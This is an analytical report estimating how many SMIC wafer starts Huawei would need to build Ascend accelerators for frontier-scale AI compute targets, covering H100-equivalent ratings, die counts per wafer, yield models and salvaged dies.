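# Wafer starts needed for frontier-scale AI compute on 7 nm and 5 nm-class nodes

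## What a wafer start is and how a compute target becomes a wafer count

Chip factories, or fabs, build processors on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 300 mm across in modern plants. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production. The industry gives a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month (wspm). In US law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023) measures it in wafer starts per year. Counting wafers makes sense because a fab's own machines and floor space determine how many it can take in, whereas the number of chips on each wafer depends on the customer's design.

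The most capable AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and the companies that develop these models buy accelerators by the hundred thousand. The largest supplier is Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures Nvidia's chips. China's main domestic alternative is the Ascend line, which Huawei designs and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes silicon for. Export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines, so how much AI compute China can make for itself depends heavily on how many wafers SMIC can start and how many working chips each wafer yields.

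Converting a compute target to a wafer count takes two steps. The target is usually stated in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak arithmetic throughput of an Nvidia H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022. The unit doesn't measure memory, networking or software. The first step divides the target by one accelerator's H100e rating to get the number of accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026 and rates them at 880,000 H100e in total, or about 0.59 each. The second step converts accelerators to wafers and accounts for manufacturing losses.

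### From blank wafer to server

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, is a convenient example, although many of its dies came from TSMC rather than SMIC. Production begins with a blank wafer, which the fab coats with a light-sensitive film. A scanner projects a pattern onto the film through a mask. Other machines etch that pattern into the layer below or deposit new material, and the cycle repeats many times, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. Some wafers break or are processed incorrectly, and the fab scraps them. The share of wafers that complete the process is called the line yield.

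A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular dies. Each 910C die measures about 665 mm², and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank report from March 2025, puts the number per wafer at roughly 80. These are gross dies, meaning all whole dies, working or not. A source told CSIS that about 16 of SMIC's 80 were fully functional, and that an unknown number of others worked with degraded performance. Designers expect some defects and build in redundant circuits, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die. For counting wafers, die yield is the share of gross dies that the manufacturer can sell, including salvaged ones.

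A die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more compute in one device place several dies side by side. The 910C has two, which sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies, connected to the compute dies by thousands of fine wires. The complete package counts as one accelerator. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, so a production estimate for a two-die product can be wrong by a factor of two.

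CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. A failure at this stage wastes dies that have already passed their tests, along with the memory beside them. The working accelerators go into servers, which are then mounted in racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, for instance, connects 384 Ascends across 16 racks, so it contains 768 compute dies if the accelerators are 910Cs.

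### 7 nm-class chips without extreme-ultraviolet light

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The "7 nm" in a node's name no longer corresponds to any particular length on the chip. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process in mass production. Its tightest wiring repeats every 32.5 nm, which is finer than the 36 nm in the chips Intel currently ships on its much more advanced 18A process. Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the 107.7 million of N6, a late member of TSMC's 7 nm family.

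SMIC calls these processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of using nanometre labels, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). In the same article, Xie Zhifeng, a SMIC co-founder, puts the performance of Chinese logic chips at 7 nm and 5 nm levels. N+3 is sometimes called a 5 nm-class process, but Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would need a further generation, N+4, to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, about 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

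SMIC makes these chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners because export controls have kept every extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine out of China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives the smallest feature a scanner can print as k1 × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how much light the lens collects, and k1 is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. DUV light of 193 nm and the best available lens (NA of 1.35) give features of about 36 nm, or lines that repeat every 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. To get finer lines from a DUV scanner, the fab prints a coarse line, deposits a thin film on both its sides and removes the original, leaving two lines. Repeating the process leaves four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that the transistor fins on N+3 start from a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and reach 32 nm after two doublings. The wiring, which repeats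 every 32.5 nm, also needs two doublings because one reaches only about 36 nm. TSMC's N6 needs only one for its tightest wiring. The extra steps require more masks and machine time and make it more likely that a pattern will be misaligned with the one beneath it, so wafers cost more, take longer to make and contain more defective dies.

TSMC and Intel have both made 7 nm products without EUV, according to *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, James's analysis of the chip in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone.

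### Cost limits and physical limits

Much of the commentary on SMIC treats these penalties as economic. SemiAnalysis says fourfold patterning is generally the furthest a generation of DUV tools can be stretched economically. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that experts doubt it would pay to go beyond the present 5 nm-class efforts. According to an older Financial Times report, relayed by Asia Times, SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable 5 nm and 7 nm products.

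These limits are a matter of cost, which a government can choose to pay. James argues that China "could ignore the profit motive and crank up production". Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, likewise judge that one of ASML's older DUV scanners can handle 7 nm-class logic, and probably something finer, if the economics of throughput and yield do not matter or are subsidised.

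A subsidy can cover the financial loss from low yield, but it cannot replace the missing dies. Suppose a fab can start 10,000 wafers a month, with 80 dies on each. It produces 320,000 good dies a month at a die yield of 40%, but only 160,000 at 20%, and the scanner and etching time used on the failed dies is lost. Repeated patterning reduces output further because the added steps take up machine time, so the same equipment can process fewer wafers, and the added defects leave fewer good dies on each wafer.

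The distinction helps explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phone processors but will not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields on such large dies will be low. Yet according to Epoch AI, the compute dies of Huawei's current Ascend 950 are made on N+3, and the first version was in mass production in early 2026. Huawei improved its yield by shrinking the dies to about 400 mm². Even without that change, a yield that would ruin a commercial foundry may be tolerable to a buyer with no other supplier. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* likewise argues that, for China, a low-yield domestic chip is better than none. For such a buyer, the relevant quantity is the number of wafers used per accelerator.

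Physical limits do change, but usually over years rather than months. CSIS's sources said that SMIC had enough scanners to expand its 7 nm output but was short of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. It then obtained such machines from other Chinese firms, and the size of the building became the bottleneck. Scanners may also become easier to get, since *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) describes a report that China has developed its own DUV machines. As of July 2026, Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, still considered SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. However, both Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI expect HBM to run short before wafers do.

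### The formula

The number of wafers a fab must start for a given number of accelerators is:

**wafer starts = (accelerators × compute dies per accelerator) ÷ (gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield × line yield)**

The values in the right-hand column below are invented round numbers, for illustration only.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Complete, working packages required | 100,000 |
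| Compute dies per accelerator | Logic dies in each package | 2 |
| Gross dies per wafer | Whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not | 100 |
| Die yield | Share of gross dies that the maker can sell | 50% |
| Packaging yield | Share of assembled accelerators that work | 80% |
| Line yield | Share of started wafers that reach the end of production | 100% |

The wafer count can be worked out backwards from the number of finished accelerators. If 80% of assembled accelerators work, the packaging plant must assemble 125,000 to get 100,000. At two compute dies each, those need 250,000 good dies. Half of all dies fail, so the fab must make 500,000, which takes 5,000 finished wafers at 100 dies per wafer. This example assumes no wafers are lost during processing, so the fab starts 5,000, or about 417 wafer starts per month (wspm) over a year. The count covers only compute dies, since memory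 dies and interposers come from separate wafers.

The model behind Epoch AI's dataset on AI chip components uses a shorter formula, which divides units by the product of dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. Its dies-per-wafer figure already allows for the number of dies in each accelerator, so in the example it would be 50, not 100. The only other difference is that it omits line yield. Epoch AI can leave this out because it estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue on shipments, and therefore counts demand in completed wafers. A comparison with SMIC's capacity in wspm has to count the wafers that entered the line. At a line yield of 95%, the same 100,000 accelerators would take about 5,263 starts.

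Because each yield is in the denominator, halving any one of them doubles the number of wafers needed. In the example, lowering the die yield from 50% to 25% raises the count from 5,000 wafers to 10,000, as does a packaging yield of 40% or a line yield of 50%. Halving two of the yields quadruples the count. A proportional change in any of the three yields has the same effect on the compute wafer count, but a packaging failure also destroys HBM.

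By the same arithmetic, a given increase in die yield saves more wafers when yield is low. Raising the example's die yield from 20% to 30% saves 4,167 wafers, while raising it from 50% to 60% saves 833. Patel and colleagues therefore treat higher yield as a way for SMIC to increase Ascend output without taking wafers from other customers. With the early-2025 figures that CSIS collected (80 gross dies per wafer, 20% die yield and 75% packaging yield) and no wafers lost on the production line, the 384 accelerators in one CloudMatrix system would require 64 wafers, or 32 if die yield were 40%.

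## How many accelerators a frontier-scale target requires

The wafer formula starts from a number of accelerators, and that number depends on what counts as frontier scale. The bar rises quickly. In Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centre at each date, Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had about 690,000 by March 2026, which means the record doubled roughly every seven months. Wafer counts are comparable only if the target stays put. Three fixed targets span the useful range:

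- Target A: a cluster of 100,000 H100e.
- Target B: a cluster of 1 million H100e.
- Target C: a year's output equal to Nvidia's in 2026, or 23 million H100e.

### The targets compared with real data centres

Target A is two years out of date by US standards but is still about the size of the largest sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e in operation in November 2026. They worked mainly from satellite images. Four of the buildings have the dense rooftop cooling that AI servers need, and the size and number of the cooling units suggest 286 MW of IT power, the electricity available to the computers. Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the mix of Ascends it had been selling four months earlier. Excluding one building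 that had not yet opened, they estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, because the estimate depends on so many inferences.

According to Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger*, the fourth building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e in December 2026, almost exactly target A. Cottier and Bye thought only two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's Wuhu. A few days earlier, however, Epoch AI had cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 in *AI data centers updates*. Target A is also close to what Chinese developers now plan. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, mentions a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would come to about 80,000 H100e.

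Target B corresponds to the largest sites in the world in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page lists SpaceX's second Memphis site at 1.112 million H100e. SpaceX installed about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors there, followed by about 330,000 of the later GB300s, for a total of about 440,000 chips at about 2.5 H100e each. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, passed one million H100e on 1 November, when it reached 1.019 million. The next three sites in Epoch AI's ranking are New Carlisle (818,000), Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000) and Google's Pryor (637,000). Only two known sites meet target B, and it will soon fall below the frontier, since Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.824 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027.

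These figures are estimates too. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has published two figures for Colossus 2 in different listings, 946 MW and 1,246 MW. At the same compute per megawatt, the higher figure would mean about 1.5 million H100e. The lower figure is better supported because the chip counts for Colossus 2 come from SpaceX's securities filing, but target B can't be stated more precisely than "about a million."

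Target C is the total compute of the chips Nvidia produces in a year, rather than the compute at one site. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, with a combined 23 million H100e. That would fill about twenty sites the size of Colossus 2. Nvidia's chips would average 3.9 H100e each. Producing 5.9 million Ascend 950s would match Nvidia's chip count but supply only about 13% of its compute.

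### Rating the Ascend chips

A chip's H100e rating is its peak speed divided by that of an H100. Chipmakers give peak speeds in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), or 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, and the speed depends on how many bits each number uses. An H100 peaks at 0.989 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats such as FP16 and BF16, and at 1.979 PFLOPS in the 8-bit format FP8. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 rate by 1.979. It uses dense rates, which exclude the higher speeds some chips can reach by skipping zeros. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows the same method and also accepts rates in INT8, an 8-bit integer format.

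The Ascend 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 rate by 0.989 PFLOPS instead. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16 compute for a system of 384 of these chips, which is 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, or 0.79 H100e. Cottier and Bye use 0.76 H100e, which implies about 0.75 PFLOPS. The two estimates are close enough to use a rating of 0.8 H100e here. Using 0.76 instead would raise the chip counts below by 5%.

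In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a Huawei keynote, Xu (2025) rated the Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, or about 0.5 H100e. Huawei's system ratings are consistent with this. Its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a set of cabinets that works as one machine, has 8,192 chips and is rated at 8,000 PFLOPS. A smaller version that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 has 1,024 chips and is rated at 1,000 PFLOPS, as 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会*. All of these figures are Huawei's ratings, not measured speeds.

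Applying the two ratings to Huawei's 2026 production of 430,000 910Cs (0.79 H100e each) and 1.07 million 950s (0.505 each) also gives Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e.

The newer 950 has a lower H100e rating than the 910C partly because its dies are smaller and partly because of the number format used for the comparison. If the 950's 16-bit rate is half its FP8 rate, as on the H100, it reaches 0.5 PFLOPS in 16-bit work, against 0.78 for the 910C. In FP8, the 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS, while the 910C would have to do the same work at its 16-bit speed, which is only about 0.4 of an H100's FP8 rate. A developer that trains in 8-bit formats would therefore get more from a 950 than from a 910C, despite the 950's lower H100e rating.

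Dividing each target by the ratings gives the number of working accelerators. The last column is for the Ascend 960, Huawei's next chip.

| Target | Compute (H100e) | Ascend 910C (0.8 each) | Ascend 950 (0.5 each) | Ascend 960 (1.0 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 1 million | 1.25 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| C | 23 million | 28.75 million | 46 million | 23 million |

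Target A would take about 326 of Huawei's 384-chip 910C systems. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on the company's annual conference. If each held all 384 chips, together they would contain around 300,000 H100e, three times target A, but they are spread across many customers and sites.

Announcements that count "cards" need the same conversion. Horinger's sixth building, for example, can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s, which would provide half the compute of target A. Epoch AI's estimate for the building is lower, about 38,000 H100e, because it assumes that chips will occupy only 76% of the rack space, the rate reported for the district.

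### The Ascend 960

Xu's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8, twice the 950's rate and almost exactly one H100e. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei now expects one version, the 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original target. The other version, the 960PR, should follow in the third quarter, according to 财经网.

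The FP8 rating seems unchanged under the new schedule. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, gives 2 PFLOPS for the 960DT. *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026) gives 8,000 PFLOPS for Huawei's 4,096-chip Atlas 960E, which is also about 2 PFLOPS per chip. The 960PR may be faster than planned in the 4-bit format FP4. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports double the expected FP4 performance. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) gives 120,000 PFLOPS for clusters of 15,488 chips. That is 7.7 PFLOPS per chip, presumably in FP4, compared with 4 in the 2025 roadmap. Since H100e uses FP8, none of this changes the rating of 1.0.

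There are two reasons not to rely on the 960 column yet. First, the chip will be ready in early 2027 but will take longer to reach data centres in large numbers. 董 reports that Huawei will release the air-cooled version of its 960 SuperPoD in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Second, Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and the 960 on the same N+3 process, so Huawei would have to get most of the extra speed from larger dies or more of them. Halving the number of accelerators would therefore not halve the number of wafers needed.

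### Starting from a training run

Some targets come as a training run instead of a cluster: a developer wants to carry out a certain number of operations by a certain date. The number of accelerators is then:

**accelerators = total operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × seconds)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic throughput that the run uses. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

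A run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 735,000 Ascend 950 chips, assuming a peak of 0.5 PFLOPS per chip in BF16 and 35% utilisation. At that utilisation, each chip averages 0.175 PFLOPS, or 1.36 × 10²¹ operations over the 7.776 million seconds of the run. Xu's speech lists BF16 among the chip's formats but doesn't include a rate for it, so the 0.5 PFLOPS figure assumes the same two-to-one ratio of FP8 to BF16 throughput as on the H100. The 960's rate in the next table rests on the same assumption.

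| Chip | Peak BF16 rate | Chips at 35% utilisation | Chips at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 PFLOPS | 471,000 | 824,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.5 PFLOPS (assumed) | 735,000 | 1.29 million |
| Ascend 960 | 1.0 PFLOPS (assumed) | 367,000 | 643,000 |

Utilisation makes as much difference as the choice of chip. The range of 20% to 35% comes from Yang Chaobin, a Huawei executive director, whom 李 quotes as saying that the company's UnifiedBus interconnect raises utilisation on a 100,000-chip cluster from the lower figure to the higher. The interconnect is meant to reduce the time spent on communication, which takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers, according to the conference account in 财经网. The same account cites a Huawei simulation in which clusters of 4,000-chip SuperPoDs improved utilisation by a factor of 2.75 over clusters of eight-chip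 servers. Going from 20% to 35% is an improvement of only 1.75 times, so the two claims must compare different systems or rest on different assumptions. Without measurements from a customer, 35% is better read as what Huawei hopes to achieve than as a typical result, and the right-hand column deserves at least as much weight.

If the developer could do the whole run in FP8 at the same utilisation, the 950's peak would double and the number of 950s needed would fall from 735,000 to about 367,000, but the number of 910Cs needed would not change.

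At 35% utilisation, the run needs about 370,000 H100e, which is between targets A and B. In 90 days, a target A cluster could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and a target B cluster could perform ten times as many.

Developers seldom publish the compute behind their leading models, so it is harder to establish how 10²⁷ operations compares with the largest runs of 2026, but the hardware sets an upper limit. At 35% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁷ would occupy the entire site for a month or a third of it for three months. Epoch AI lists three users there (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business), and a data centre can run many jobs at once, so a single run on a third of the site is quite plausible. This makes 10²⁷ look like a reasonable size for a frontier run in 2026, though the hardware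 permits larger ones.

Any fixed target for frontier scale will soon be too low, because the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolates this trend to about 2.5 million H100e for the largest training run two years on. A run of that size would need 5 million Ascend 950s.

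### What H100e leaves out

Two clusters with the same H100e total can differ greatly in usefulness. Huawei, for example, sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die and the same rating but different memory bandwidth. The 950PR has 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT has 4 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Xu described the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage at which a model processes a prompt, and the 950DT as the one for training and for generating text. By rating, 200,000 chips of either version meet target A, but only the 950DT suits the training runs for which developers usually want such a cluster. Epoch AI expects about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which would be enough for target A but less than half of what the 735,000-chip run needs.

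Epoch AI considers the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT comparable to an H100's, and reaching a given H100e total takes two 950DTs for every H100. A cluster of 950DTs that meets target A would therefore have about twice the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. Because generating text depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, H100e may understate the cluster's capacity for that work.

For training, the larger number of chips is mostly a disadvantage, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Target A takes about 40,000 of Nvidia's B300s but 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that all of them can send data at 0.9 TB/s simultaneously, but traffic that leaves the rack drops to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Huawei's 384-chip system gives every chip 0.4 TB/s to any other, while its Atlas 950 offers 1 TB/s per chip across 8,192 chips. Epoch AI points out that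 the 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can put data into the shared network, not the rate at which it can reach a distant chip. The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and long-distance traffic can hit congestion at each level. Huawei hasn't published figures that would show the extent of this congestion. Even a full Atlas 950 has only about 4% of the chips in a target A cluster, so a run on the whole cluster would also depend on the links between Atlas 950 systems.

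Software widens the gap further. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. In the best-known test, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

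More recent evidence is more favourable to Chinese chips, but less clear. They are beginning to power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan did so, large-scale training on Chinese hardware is possible. But even if all 50,000 accelerators were 910Cs, they would amount to 40,000 H100e, well short of target A. Meituan's run would therefore be weak evidence that a cluster of 2 million 950s could train one model efficiently.

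Chips fail, so an operator that wants to keep a cluster at full size has to buy spares. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, but availability measures how much of the time the system is usable, not how many chips will need replacing. An assumed 5% allowance for spares, which is a round number rather than a measured failure rate, raises target A from 125,000 to 131,250 910Cs, or from 200,000 to 210,000 950s, and target B from 2 million to 2.1 million 950s. It raises the 90-day training run from 735,000 chips to about 772,000. Target C needs no allowance because Nvidia's 5.9 million chips already include its customers' spares.

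## How many working dies one wafer gives

The wafer formula includes the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer and the die yield, which is the share of those dies the maker can sell. Geometry gives the die count to within a few per cent. The yield is much less certain because SMIC doesn't publish it, and press reports from late 2024 and early 2025 put it between 20% and 50% for dies of the same size.

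### Fitting rectangles on a round wafer

The compute die of the Ascend 910B measures 21.32 × 31.22 mm, or about 665 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which describes a set of die photographs. The 910C uses two dies of this size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², and dividing one area by the other gives 106 dies. That is too many. As the textbook exercise *Integrated Circuit Cost* explains, simple division ignores the strip along the round edge where a rectangular die can't fit. The usual approximation subtracts the lost dies:

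**gross dies = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)**

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second is the wafer's circumference, πd, divided by the diagonal of a square die, √(2S). It estimates how many dies the edge cuts through, as if they lay corner to corner around the rim. For the 910B and 910C die, the formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80, the same number CSIS's sources gave. For the Ascend 950, whose compute dies measure about 400 mm², it gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143.

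| Die | Area | Gross dies per wafer | Lost at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone processor) | 137 mm² | 459 | 11% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 19% |
| Ascend 910 (2019, made by TSMC) | 456 mm² | 124 | 20% |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 24% |
| Largest printable die | 850 mm² | 60 | 27% |

The last row is the limit set by the scanner, which exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, each at most 26 × 33 mm. The 910B die fits inside with little room to spare, so each exposure prints only one.

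The formula leaves out the die's proportions, the narrow lanes along which a saw later cuts the wafer, and the outermost few millimetres of the wafer, where processing is unreliable. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared such formulas with exact counts for dies of different areas and shapes and supplied corrected coefficients. A simpler check is to count the dies directly. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, did this for the original Ascend 910 die, allowing 0.1 mm for the cutting lanes and 3 mm at the wafer's edge, and got 120 dies, compared with 124 from the formula.

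With the same allowances, the number of 910B dies that fit depends on how the grid of dies is positioned on the wafer. The wafer holds 85 if its centre falls in the middle of a die, 80 if it falls on a corner, and 76 if it falls in the middle of a long side. For a 400 mm² die, assumed to be square, the count is between 137 and 148. The formula's results, 80 and 143 respectively, are near the middle of these ranges.

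A fab would choose the best layout, but it also gives up some die positions to the test structures it builds on every wafer to monitor the process. Fabs put these structures in the cutting lanes where they can, but according to Semiconductor Digest, they often have to sacrifice whole die positions, which wastes more of the wafer when dies are large. Losing three positions would remove 3.8% of the 910B dies and 2.1% of the 950 dies. These corrections are small next to the uncertainty about yield, so 80 and 143 are good enough.

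### From defects to yield

The simplest model of die yield assumes that defects fall at random. Suppose a process leaves an average of D chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then has D·A defects on average. To find the probability that it has none, divide the die into n tiny squares, each of which contains a defect with probability D·A/n. The probability that all n squares are clean is (1 − D·A/n)ⁿ. This is the binomial model, which *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes as the starting point of the field. As the squares get smaller and n gets larger, the expression approaches the Poisson model:

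**Y = e^(−D·A)**

Under this model, doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a process that yields 70% on one die yields 49% on a die twice as large. Epoch AI gives an example based on the Kirin 9020, Huawei's 137 mm² phone processor. It assumes a 70% yield, which is not a measured figure and implies a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die is 5.8 times as large, so it would yield 0.7^5.8, or about 12%. At the same defect density, the 910C's die would yield 18% and the 950's 35%. The example shows why a good yield on phone chips is weak evidence of a good yield on large AI chips.

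Real defects tend to cluster. A contaminated or badly adjusted machine may ruin one region of a wafer and leave the rest almost clean. For a given average number of defects, clustering raises yield, because several defects on the same die can kill it only once. To allow for this, yield modellers let the average number of faults per die vary from place to place, and average e^(−λ) over all its possible values, where λ is the local average. If λ follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, the result is the negative binomial model:

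**Y = (1 + D·A/α)^(−α)**

The cluster parameter, α, is low when defects cluster strongly. As α rises, the negative binomial formula approaches the Poisson model, and *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* treats clustering as negligible once α exceeds 4 or 5. For a die that averages one defect, the Poisson yield is 37%, while the negative binomial yield is 44% when α is 2 and 40% when α is 5.

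*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), which presents a cost model for chips built from several dies, lists the negative binomial and Seed's model, which has the same form, as the two most widely used yield models. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) still uses the negative binomial, multiplying a die count by the yield and rounding down to get working dies per wafer. It also treats the number of working chips as random. With 80 dies and a 40% yield, a wafer gives 32 good dies on average, and most wafers would give between 23 and 41 even without defect clustering. Over 10,000 wafers, these differences almost cancel out, so they hardly matter for a factory.

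The choice of yield model matters most when extrapolating from a small die to a large one. In Epoch AI's example, an α of 2 would raise the predicted yield of the 800 mm² die from 12% to 22%. The Ascend calculation is safer because it goes the other way, from the reported yields of the 665 mm² die to the unknown yield of the 400 mm² die. If the large die yields 40%, the Poisson model predicts 58% for the small one, and the negative binomial model with an α of 2 predicts 55%. Because these predictions are so close, the low, central and high cases use the Poisson model, which needs only one parameter.

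### Selling dies with faulty cores

Both models count any die with a defect as dead, so they leave out dies that a maker sells with faulty cores switched off. CSET found that Huawei sold the 910B in at least four versions with between 20 and 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the original 910. CSET suggested that both dies may have had 32 cores but SMIC's yields were too low for Huawei to activate more than 25, or that Huawei may have designed a smaller die to get more from each wafer.

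The die photographs don't fit either explanation well, because they appear to show only 25 cores on a die 46% larger than the original. Tom's Hardware suspects that SMIC's process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's. The drop from 32 cores to 25 therefore comes from the design, and only the reductions from 25 to as few as 20 look like salvage. CSET believes that Huawei cut its top model from 25 active cores to 24.

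A small change like that can make a large difference. On the original 910, the cores occupied about 40% of the die. Suppose the share is the same on the 910B, that a defect anywhere else is fatal, and that 20% of dies have no defects at all. The Poisson model then gives these yields:

| Working cores required, out of 25 | Share of dies that qualify |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20% |
| 24 | 33% |
| 23 | 37% |
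| 20 | 38% |

Tolerating one bad core raises the yield by almost two-thirds, but lowering the minimum from 23 working cores to 20 adds very little, because few dies have that many bad cores. Defects in the other 60% of the die limit the yield to 38%. The actual limit is probably somewhat higher, since much of that area is cache, which usually has spare rows. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) gives a fuller version of this calculation, estimating a negative binomial yield for each module of a die and then simulating production to find the effective yield with redundancy.

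Huawei does the same with the Ascend 950. Glenn K. Lockwood's technical notes, which draw on Huawei's whitepaper, list 36 cores across the chip's two compute dies. Huawei sells the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of them active, and the 950PR with 32 or 28. Its first 950PR card, the Atlas 350, went on sale in March 2026 with 28 active cores. The lack of a 36-core 950PR might mean that SMIC makes few flawless dies, but Huawei may equally be saving the best ones for the 950DT or limiting the card's power use.

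Salvage raises the number of accelerators per wafer but lowers the compute in each. The 28-core 950PR peaks at 804 TFLOPS in FP8 (0.41 H100e) and the 32-core version at 919 TFLOPS (0.46 H100e). Only the full 36-core version exceeds the standard rating of 0.5, at 0.52. A cluster of 100,000 H100e (target A) would need about 246,000 of the 28-core chips, compared with 200,000 at the standard rating. The notes give 16-bit speeds of 425 to 547 TFLOPS, depending on the number of cores, which supports the 500 TFLOPS assumed for the 950 in the training-run estimates.

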